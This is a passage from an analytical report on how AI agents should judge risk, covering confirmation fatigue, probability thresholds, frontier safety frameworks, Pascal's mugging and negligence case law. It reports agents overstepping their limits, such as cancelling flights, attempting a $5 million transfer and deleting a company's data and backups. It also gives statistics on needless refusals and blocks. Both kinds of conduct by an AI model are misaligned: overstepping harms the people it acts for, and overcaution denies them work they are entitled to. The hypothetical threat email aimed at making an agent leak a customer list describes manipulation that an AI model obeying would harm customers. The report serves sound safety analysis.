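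The four models in the main test asked many useless questions (precision was between 26.3% and 56.5%) and missed many of the gaps that mattered (recall was between 14.0% and 61.2%). Given all the information, they solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks within three attempts, but they solved only between 1% and 39% when they had to decide what to ask. The simulated colleague counted a question as relevant only if it concerned one of the planted gaps, so a real colleague might have found some of the other questions reasonable. Even so, telling these agents to ask more often would probably have produced many more useless questions.

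Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and seeking approval or confirmation in 11%. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

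Experienced users want some of these interruptions. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 regular users of coding agents preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small, but a preference for milestones is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires agents to ask about every possible harm.

### Confirmation fatigue

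Constant questions can also weaken the protection they are meant to provide. If nearly every prompt concerns something harmless, people get used to approving without reading, a habit called confirmation fatigue or approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are safe.

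Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one of the permission prompts contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic now uses by default instead of these prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the automated check still missed 11%.

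Data from real sessions shows the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Some people give up on approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described giving up on reviewing what their agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information,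 so an agent would be wrong to take their repeated approvals as a sign of trust.

Fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The first group had to decide on every action and approved 40.3% of those seven. A second group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that came up for a decision. They saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average, against 18) and still approved a larger share. Some of the approvals were harmless, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% of the first group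 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

These results weaken the assumption in the forty storage volumes example that asking the owner removes the whole 0.5% risk. If owners caught mistakes only as often as Anthropic's testers did, asking would leave a risk of about 0.43%, while the $1 check leaves 0.02%. Owners who get a single question about their own data would surely catch a larger share of mistakes than the testers did, but one administrator who gets forty such questions in a row might not.

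### Can an agent be both safer and more useful?

A developer can reduce an agent's needless stops in two ways. One is to make the agent more likely to act, which usually lets more harmful actions through. The other is to improve its ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, which can reduce both needless stops and harmful actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for the trade-off between blocking ordinary actions and missing dangerous ones. The automated check begins with a fast filter instructed to block when in doubt. On its own, the filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the filter flags, cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised missed dangerous actions to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 real examples, but the direction of the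 change is clear.

The trade-off between unsafe completions and needless refusals doesn't hold across the 13 models that Asif and colleagues tested. The two rates have a correlation of about 0.94, so the models that did more harm also refused more legitimate work. Liu and colleagues found a weak trade-off, with a correlation of −0.25 between success at acting and success at stopping, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The results may differ partly because Asif and colleagues included some much weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are bad at both acting and stopping.

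Trinh and colleagues provide more direct evidence of the effects of training than a comparison between models can, because they trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a reward based on their combined score for questions. The model asked more precise questions, resolved more of the gaps and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. *When Tools Get in the Way* also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which training on structured reasoning reduced needless refusals without weakening safety. In the dining hall trial, a better model of pedestrians similarly let the robot finish more of its runs with fewer near-collisions.

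Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping when they should, while successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping.

### When a needless stop is worth the price

It is reasonable to accept some needless stops to prevent irreversible harm. Often it becomes clear only afterwards whether a stop was needless. If an agent checks 200 of the storage volumes at $1 each, on average 199 checks will find nothing and the other will probably save $20,000 worth of data.

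Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of over-caution. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over a million actions, the fast filter alone would stop about 100 more dangerous actions than the two-stage check, but it would also needlessly block about 81,000 more ordinary ones. That is roughly 780 needless blocks for each extra dangerous action stopped. In Claude Code, a block usually leads to one retry, because the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route. At five cents a retry, 780 blocks cost $39, which is cheap for saving a production database but expensive for preventing a misplaced file. If each block instead took a minute of somebody's attention, 780 blocks would take 13 hours.

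This is a reason to concentrate the extra caution on irreversible actions, which are rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked for confirmation only before those would ask about one action in 125, which might be few enough that people would read the prompts. The 0.8% figure relies on Claude's own classifications. About half of the actions also came from software engineering, so the share could be quite different for an agent that sends emails or makes payments all day.

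Current agents don't concentrate their caution in this way. In Liu and colleagues' tests, when the right response was to stop, agents refused 63.0% of the time if the task would have changed something and 62.0% if it only called for a report. Seven models canceled a flight before raising a contradiction in the instructions for rebooking it, which could have left a real traveler with no flight. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Even an unnecessary question would have done little harm in either case.

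An agent also has to recognize irreversible actions to be more careful with them, and it may not be able to do so from the command alone. For example, the agent at PocketOS would have had to look up whether Railway's delay on deletions covered those made through the API, which it didn't.

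## Can a probability threshold decide which harms matter?

Under a probability threshold *t*, an agent considering an action *a* may ignore a harm *h* when P(h | a) < t. The agent can then disregard the remote chains of events that would paralyze it under possibilistic caution. For example, it can rename a file without considering whether a hospital depends on the old name, because the chance of that is far below any *t* a developer would choose.

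Engineers have used rules of this form since the 1950s, when Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed chance-constrained programming, a method of planning under uncertainty. The planner chooses the action a with the highest expected value among those that satisfy the chance constraint P(failure | a) ≤ δ, where δ is the maximum allowed probability of failure. For example, a delivery robot might take the fastest route on which its chance of hitting someone is at most one in 100,000.

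In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, the limit often applies instead to the average of a harm score, called the cost. If every failure scores 1 and the average score per run must stay below 0.01, the chance that a given run includes a failure is also below 1%. If failures have different scores, the average is a weaker guide to the worst runs, because an agent could stay within the limit with thousands of harmless runs and one terrible one.

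### Thresholds in other industries

Regulators call a risk de minimis when it is so small that a decision-maker may legitimately ignore it, and *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022) uses the same definition. American regulators often set the cutoff at a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer.

Aviation has a different probability limit for each level of severity. The table shows the limits in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers.

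| Failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

A failure with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour would happen about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Manufacturers don't have to prove that they meet the limit for minor failures, and meeting the limit for catastrophic failures isn't enough by itself. If experience shows that a failure can occur, manufacturers can't dismiss it just by calculating that its probability is below one in a billion per flight hour.

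*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples of thresholds from other industries. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two such limits and require operators to keep any risk that falls between them "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

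There is no consensus on the right value of *t*. Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a given individual, but Koessler and colleagues suspect the regulators copied the figure from each other. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the maximum acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

### Do frontier AI companies state a number?

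The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. These frameworks govern the company's own decisions, such as whether to release a model, rather than how an agent should treat a storage volume. They are still a natural place to look for how much risk a company considers too much.

Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies had set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, but no risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. They also observed that when companies chose which capabilities to set thresholds for, they mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and rarely how likely that harm was. In that respect, the companies were closer to guarding against possible harms than to applying a probability threshold.

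*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies and found none that combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI, for example, counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but didn't specify what probability of such a harm the company would accept.

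xAI published numbers and later moved away from them. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, its 2025 criteria required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The post considers these thresholds nearly meaningless. They do at least allow an outsider to check whether a model passed, but they measure behavior on a test and say nothing about the chance that anyone gets hurt. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), issued that December, still promised quantitative thresholds. In the version of June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the section on accepting risks mentions tiers and safety margins but gives no figure, and the final decision rests on "an overall judgment".

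Other companies also rely on capabilities or general wording. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on capability levels, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is based on how much a model would help someone carry out a threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the risks of a highly capable model to be "sufficiently minimized" before release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) noted that some updated frameworks still lacked quantitative thresholds.

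One reason is that these risks are hard to estimate. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that a risk threshold measures risk directly but is difficult to implement reliably. Koessler and colleagues point to the lack of past incidents, the poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and a company's incentive to produce low estimates if a high one would stop a release. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them, mainly by helping companies choose capability thresholds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) goes further and favors an explicit limit, such as less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year.

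### Many small risks

Suppose the agent in the storage example uses a threshold of 1%. Each volume has a 0.5% chance of holding live data, so the agent may delete all forty without checking them. The chance that it destroys live data at least once is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. The company's expected loss is 40 × 0.5% × $20,000 = $4,000, and $40 worth of checks would reduce that loss to $160.

The obvious fix is to apply the 1% limit to the whole batch. The agent then can't delete everything immediately, but it can after checking, which lowers the chance of any loss to 1 − 0.9998⁴⁰, or about 0.8%. Planners who work with chance constraints often divide the limit among the individual steps. Here each deletion could have a risk of up to 1%/40 = 0.025%, and a checked deletion has a risk of 0.02%. Dividing the limit this way keeps the total risk within 1% even if the individual risks are related,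 because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion came from this kind of division. According to the FAA, British regulators working on the Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, which gave all system failures a total allowance of one in 10 million. Analyzing every hazard together proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of the total.

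A limit on the total probability of loss makes an agent stricter as its workload grows, even if each task is no riskier. With 5,000 volumes, an agent limited to a 1% chance of any loss could check and delete only 50. It would have to ask the owners of the other 4,950, at a cost of more than $74,000. Checking and deleting all 5,000 would cost $5,000 and leave an expected loss of $20,000.

Somebody has to decide which actions to count together under a probability limit. The limit could cover a task, a day, or everything that all copies of the agent do in a year. An agent can add up the risks in its own task, but it usually can't see what the other copies are doing, so the developer or deployer is responsible for any limit on all the copies. They can pass it on to the agent as a smaller limit for each task.

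### One harm under several descriptions

A threshold can also give different answers depending on how specifically the harm is described. If *t* is 0.4%, the agent must guard against a 0.5% chance of destroying live data. But suppose the data could be payroll records, customer records, source code, contracts or email, with a 0.1% chance of each. Judged separately, each harm is below the threshold, so the agent may delete the volume without checking, even though the chance of destroying live data is still 0.5%.

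In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that the principle, a rule for ignoring small risks, can permit ignoring somebody's certain death. For example, the death can be divided into a million ways of dying, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so that each may be small enough to ignore. A threshold on all risks combined would avoid this, but an agent would have to add up every small risk before it could ignore any. They conclude that the principle either permits ignoring risks that matter or is unusable by anyone with limited time and information. In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) defend it as useful in practical risk analysis. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) maintain that problems arise whether the threshold applies to single risks or to all of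 them together.

One practical solution is to define the categories of harm before anyone estimates their probabilities, and to set lower limits for narrower categories. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American rocket launches. The limit used to be 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, the industry later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90. For an agent, a sensible category might be "permanent loss of this customer's data", because the customer suffers the loss whatever the file type. Choosing a category still requires judgment, since the probability that "something goes wrong" would exceed almost any threshold.

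Smith proposes to fix the threshold by replacing probability with normality. On his view, a risk is small enough to ignore if the event would be sufficiently abnormal, roughly meaning that it would call for an explanation. A bank's records vanishing overnight would call for one, but a particular lottery ticket winning would not, even though it is improbable. If each of several events is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the event that at least one of them happens. Dividing a harm into finer kinds therefore doesn't change whether it can be ignored.

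But this also means that small risks don't accumulate, just as degrees of possibility don't in Dubois and Prade's theory. If live data in a volume labeled "unused" counts as abnormal, an agent may ignore that risk whether it handles forty volumes or forty thousand. For routine work done in bulk, an agent needs probabilities that accumulate across cases. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three other objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson and outlines ways to modify the theory.

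### Small losses and disasters

Adding up probabilities across a batch doesn't account for severity. Suppose one faulty script labeled all forty volumes, so that either all of them hold live data or none do. The chance of any loss is then 0.5%, and an agent with a 1% limit on the whole batch may delete everything without checking. The same limit required checks in the original example, where the risks were independent. The expected loss is $4,000 in both cases, but now any loss would be the full $800,000.

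The solution is to lower the threshold as the harm gets worse, as aviation does. A deployer could let an agent run a 5% risk of misfiling a document but only a 0.05% risk of permanently losing a customer's data. The deployer would need to decide how quickly the threshold should fall. In the aviation table, it falls by a factor of 100 from each level of severity to the next. If doubling the loss halved the threshold, every harm would have the same maximum expected loss. Many people would want it to fall faster, because a company can recover from forty separate losses of $20,000 more easily than from one of $800,000.

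Even a threshold chosen for this particular harm leaves the storage example open. In the simplest use of risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues describe, the decision-maker may choose any precaution that brings the risk below the limit. Applied to each volume separately, the rule has these results:

| Threshold for losing a volume of live data | Cheapest permitted course | Cost for all 40 |
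|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5% | Delete straight away | $0 |
| Above 0.02%, up to 0.5% | Check, then delete | $40 |
| 0.02% or below | Ask the owner, then delete | $600 |

Nothing in the rule justifies setting *t* at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, although the choice changes the cost from $40 to $600. Asking an owner instead of checking costs an extra $14 and prevents an expected loss of only $4, which is a good reason to stop at the check. But that reason comes from comparing a precaution's cost with the loss it prevents, as the Hand formula in negligence law does, and the threshold alone doesn't include this comparison.

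### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Lowering the threshold in proportion to severity is a problem when the possible harm has no upper limit, because a large enough harm would meet the threshold however improbable it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described this problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but if you give his story any fixed probability above zero, he can promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

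The same trick could work on an agent that multiplies every probability by the size of the harm. Someone might email the agent a threat that a million people will die unless it forwards the customer list. If the agent gives this a probability of one in a billion, the expected toll is 0.001 deaths, which might already seem worse than leaking a list. If the agent still refuses, the sender can raise the threatened toll to a trillion deaths.

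Ignoring such probabilities avoids the mugging but can be reckless. With a fixed threshold of one in a million, an agent could ignore a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, an expected toll of 7,200 deaths. A threshold is also hard to justify. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men didn't worry about it. But a person can reasonably ignore an unavoidable one-in-10,000 risk and still object to somebody else imposing another.

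Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to find a middle course. Suppose you are certain to save one life, and someone offers you a trade that multiplies the number of lives by ten but cuts your chance of success by a thousandth of its current value. That seems a good trade. After 20,000 such trades, however, you have about a two-in-a-billion chance of saving an astronomical number of people and will almost certainly save nobody. To avoid this result, you must either refuse one of the trades, although it offers ten times as many lives for a slightly lower chance, or deny that a series of improvements always leaves you better off overall.

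One proposed repair is to cap the badness assigned to any outcome, but then additional deaths hardly matter beyond some point. Another is to lower the probability of a claim as the claimed harm grows, since anybody can type a larger number. This seems right for threats in emails. Hansson's test of alternative effects also helps with these, because the agent has no more reason to think that forwarding the list would prevent a million deaths than that it would cause them. Neither the lowered probability nor Hansson's test works for a vast harm that is unlikely but supported by real evidence.

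Aviation relies partly on design to prevent the worst outcomes. Under the FAA guidance, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. A similar rule for agents would be that no single unreviewed command may destroy both a company's data and its backups. Such a command seems to have destroyed both at PocketOS, where a delay on deletions would have protected the company without anyone estimating the chance of a mistake. Building in such a rule is a job for developers, deployers and cloud providers, since an agent usually can't redesign a system in the middle of a task.

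### Where do the probabilities come from?

The 0.5% is given in the storage example, but a real agent has to estimate the probability. The best source is usually a record of similar actions. If a company's agents have deleted 100,000 volumes labeled "unused" and 500 of them held live data, 0.5% is a good starting estimate for the next one. Developers and deployers are more likely than the agent to have such records. But even they may need an impractical number of trials to verify the rate of a rare harm, and records are less useful when the agent is doing something new.

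Otherwise, the agent has to estimate the risk itself. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it considers 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Language models can be well calibrated on questions with known answers, but training can make their calibration worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence on exam questions closely matched its accuracy after initial training, but matched it less closely after the further training that turned it into an assistant.

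More recent evidence about agents is less encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All were overconfident, although most could distinguish likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Newer models may do better, but judging danger was still difficult in 2026, when the two-stage check that Anthropic built for Claude Code missed 17% of a small set of real dangerous actions.

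Good calibration on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. Suppose a harm has a true probability of one in 100,000, and a model puts it at one in 1,000. The estimate is a hundred times too high, but it raises the model's average squared error, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, by only about one millionth. A test with a few thousand questions would not detect this, and it would also miss many estimates that are a hundred times too low. But if *t* is one in 10,000, the error matters a great deal, because it puts the harm above the threshold when its true probability is below it.

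The chance that an agent's reasoning is faulty also limits how low a useful threshold can be, because that chance can be much larger than the risk the agent estimates. If there is a 1% chance that the agent has misunderstood the situation, it can't honestly certify that an action meets aviation's limit of one in a billion, however small a risk it calculates.

### A cautious bound on harm

An agent could allow for this kind of error by considering several explanations of its situation and giving extra weight to the alarming ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea mathematically. It compares the explanations, called theories, to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the available evidence but who disagree about the danger. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates could hide a correct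 minority's warning, whereas the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's.

In practice, some theories are much more plausible than others. The system gives each theory τ a posterior probability P(τ | D), meaning its probability in light of the data D. It then has to decide which theories are plausible enough to count. The following invented example has three theories about a storage volume:

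| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that deletion causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| The label is correct | 90% | 0.1% |
| The label is out of date | 9% | 2% |
| The volume is a live backup | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 0.87%, so deletion passes a 1% threshold. One of the paper's methods instead multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its chance of harm, then uses the chance of harm from the theory with the highest product. The products are 0.09%, 0.18% and 0.6%. The live backup theory has the highest, so the system uses its 60% estimate and blocks the deletion. Once there is enough data, the true risk will never exceed the method's estimate, provided that the data are independent samples from the same source and the true theory is among the candidates.

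An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because each action affects what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least plausible. They keep a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimated risk is the highest among the theories they keep. In the table, an α of 0.5 keeps only the first theory and gives an estimate of 0.1%, an α of 0.05 adds the second and raises the estimate to 2%, and an α of 0.005 adds the third and raises it to 60%. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the estimate.

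Bengio and colleagues tested these methods in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game "exploded" if a reward was too high, so seeking reward conflicted with staying safe. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold C. For comparison, one guardrail had access to the true probabilities. It prevented nearly all explosions when C was low, but allowed many when C was 10%. This is another example of the aggregation problem, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a combined risk of about 93%.

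The cautious guardrails didn't clearly beat one that used the average estimate of risk. With α close to zero, they blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, they blocked few actions and the agent often exploded. In between, they performed much like the average-based guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game had 1,024 candidate theories, all equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005, which is low enough to make the guardrail over-cautious. Larger values overestimated the risk more often than the theory guaranteed, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

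The method also requires a list of theories that includes the true one and enough computing power to compare them. Bengio and colleagues list both the estimation and the risk of over-caution as open problems. If the agent in the storage example never considers that an "unused" volume might be a live backup, the bound gives no protection, however cautiously the agent weighs the theories it did consider.

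## What have courts meant by "reasonably foreseeable"?

An agent can't compare a danger with a probability threshold if it never thinks of the danger. Reasonable foreseeability also covers overlooked dangers, but only those that a reasonable person would have thought of, which are often hard to identify. Almost anything that led to an accident can seem predictable afterward, so judges have had to decide how likely a harm must have looked beforehand and how precisely anyone had to foresee it, and not all of them have agreed.

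### A cricket ball over the fence

On 9 August 1947, a batsman in Manchester hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it struck Bessie Stone on the road outside her house. She sued the club and lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in *Bolton v Stone* (1951).

The ball had traveled nearly 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. Two men who had belonged to the club for over 30 years called the hit altogether exceptional. But balls had reached the road before, perhaps six times in 38 years. Stone argued that even one such ball was enough to warn the club that another might hurt somebody.

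Lord Porter, one of the five judges, accepted that the club knew an injury was possible. But he said that if it were negligent to do anything that might possibly cause injury, nobody could safely fly an airplane or drive a car. This is much the same as the paralysis objection to possibilistic caution. For negligence, he required "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate" both the ball leaving the ground and the injury.

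This makes a large difference, because the two probabilities multiply. Six balls in 38 years is about one every six years. If one in a hundred of those balls hit somebody (an invented figure), the club could expect an injury about once in 630 years. Lord Porter didn't do this calculation or say what probability would have been enough. The trial judge had found that a reasonable person would not anticipate an injury. The Court of Appeal had decided in Stone's favor, but Lord Porter could not call the trial judge's conclusion unwarranted.

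### Oil in Sydney Harbour

In 1951, the crew of a ship called the Wagon Mound let furnace oil escape into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where workers were welding, and about two days later it caught fire, damaging the wharf and two ships moored there. The fire led to two lawsuits against the ship's operator, and both reached the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard final appeals from Australia.

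The wharf owner lost in the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *Wagon Mound (No 1)*, because the trial judge had found that the operator of the *Wagon Mound* could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The owners of the two ships won in *Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966) because different evidence led the judges to conclude that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known that the oil could catch fire, although only in rare circumstances.

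Lord Reid, who gave the Privy Council's reasons, had also sat in *Bolton v Stone*. He explained that the earlier case did not excuse everyone who ignores so small a risk. A reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it. The cricket club could have removed its risk only by giving up cricket there or building a much higher fence. The ship's crew had no reason to let the oil escape. Discharging it was illegal and wasted valuable fuel, and stopping the leak would have cost almost nothing.

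After this decision, whether a risk was too small to matter depended partly on how hard it was to avoid. If an agent could rule out a one-in-100,000 chance of loss by reading one more line of a file, it would be unreasonable to skip the line, though the agent could reasonably accept the same risk if avoiding it took a day's work.

### Two steps in Australia

In Australia, the High Court turned Lord Reid's reasoning into a two-step test in *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). Lawlife's *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt (1980) 146 CLR 40* reports that an accident on a lake left a water-skier quadriplegic. He said that signs reading "deep water" had made him think the water in front of them was deep enough for a beginner. A jury found for him, and the High Court let the verdict stand.

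The High Court of Australia quotes Justice Mason's statement of the test in full in *New South Wales v Fahy* (2007). The court first asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of injury to the claimant or to people like the claimant. Any risk that is not "far-fetched or fanciful" counts as foreseeable, even if it is extremely unlikely. The court then asks what a reasonable person would have done about the risk. The answer depends on the size of the risk, its probability, the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of a precaution, and any conflicting responsibilities the defendant had.

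Because so many risks pass the first step, the second step usually decides the case. Gemma Fahy, a police constable, developed post-traumatic stress disorder after an armed robbery in 1999. After her partner left her, she helped a doctor with a badly stabbed man, holding the man's wounds together while he gave her messages for his wife and children. Justices Gummow and Hayne had no doubt that such an injury to an officer was foreseeable, since the police had set up a psychology unit years earlier to deal with injuries of this kind. They still decided against Fahy, and the state won by four judges to three.

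The precaution they considered was an instruction that officers working in pairs should stay together and support each other unless other duties required them to separate. Their reason was that officers in an emergency would struggle to tell whether the exception applied, and that the instruction could interfere with duties the law already imposed on them. A developer who tells an agent to stop and ask "unless the task is urgent" may face a similar problem, because an agent often has to judge urgency in situations where a mistake would be serious.

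Later that year, the High Court of Australia applied the same test in *Roads and Traffic Authority of NSW v Dederer* (2007). Philip Dederer, a 14-year-old boy, had dived from a bridge into shallow water and become partly paralyzed. Justice Gummow found the risk plainly foreseeable, since the road authority had helped to pay for signs prohibiting diving. The possible injury was grave, but young people had been jumping and diving from the bridge for decades, and nobody had reported an injury in its 39 years. Changing the handrail would have cost $108,072 and a new fence about $150,000. It was doubtful that either would have stopped him, and people still jumped from a nearby bridge that had such a fence. The court therefore found that the signs were a reasonable response.

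Justice Gummow also quoted Justice Hayne's warning, from an earlier judgment, about weighing costs after the event. Suppose a $500 sign would have prevented a $5 million injury. Leaving out the sign looks inexcusable after the accident, but the authority didn't know beforehand where the accident would happen, and signs at 20,000 similar places would have cost $10 million. Someone reviewing an agent's log can easily make the same mistake. One extra check would have prevented the loss under review, but the agent would have had to make that check in every similar case.

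### Complaints that the bar is too low

Justices Callinan and Heydon also voted against Fahy, but they wanted to abolish Justice Mason's test. They thought it unrealistic to expect people to imagine every possible result of their actions and sort the results into likely, remote and fanciful. Justice Callinan had written earlier that the test "requires everyone to be a Jeremiah", after the biblical prophet of doom.

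They also argued that the test led judges to focus on the cost of precautions. If somebody could have put up a cheap warning sign, judges tended to assume that the sign would have worked and that omitting it was negligent. In one case, a driver who hit a horse argued that the road needed a sign about wild horses, although he had ignored speed limit signs for much of the journey. Chief Justice Gleeson shared some of this concern. He pointed out that sensible people do nothing about many of the hazards they face, and that otherwise "we would live in a forest of warning signs". But he thought judges had misapplied the test, and he saw no need to replace it in that case.

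Callinan and Heydon preferred to ask whether a risk was "significant enough in a practical sense", a phrase from the original trial judge in *Wagon Mound (No 2)*. Their proposal did not prevail, but Australian legislatures had already begun to change the law. Under section 5B of New South Wales' *Civil Liability Act 2002 No 22* (2002), quoted in Mondaq's *Section 5B(1) of the Civil Liability Act*, a person is not negligent in failing to take precautions against a risk unless the risk was foreseeable, it was "not insignificant", and a reasonable person would have taken those precautions.

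The change seems to have been small. According to Mondaq's *Nature of duty of care owed by occupiers of domestic premises*, the state's Court of Appeal held in 2010 that "not insignificant" is only slightly more demanding than the old test. That case concerned a ten-year-old who fell while climbing down from a bunk bed. The new test is also not purely about probability. Stacklaw's *Garzo v Liverpool/Campbelltown Christian School* summarizes a 2012 school case in which the same court considered both the probability of a fall and whether a fall could cause serious harm.

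### Injury in a stolen car

The Supreme Court of Canada set a stricter requirement in *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J.* (2018). One night in July 2006, two boys aged 15 and 16 in Paisley, Ontario, went out to steal from unlocked cars after drinking and smoking marijuana. At Rankin's Garage they found an unlocked car with its keys in the ashtray. The older boy, who had never driven on a road, took it and crashed on the highway, and the younger boy suffered a catastrophic brain injury. A jury put 37% of the blame on the garage, 23% on the driver, 10% on the injured boy and 30% on the driver's mother, who had supplied some of the alcohol.

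The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the garage owed the injured boy nothing. Justice Karakatsanis, for the majority, accepted that the garage should have foreseen a theft. That would have been enough if the car's owner had sued over the loss of the car, but the boy was suing over a physical injury, so he needed evidence that a thief might drive dangerously. "The fact that something is possible does not mean that it is reasonably foreseeable", she wrote, since any harm that has happened must have been possible.

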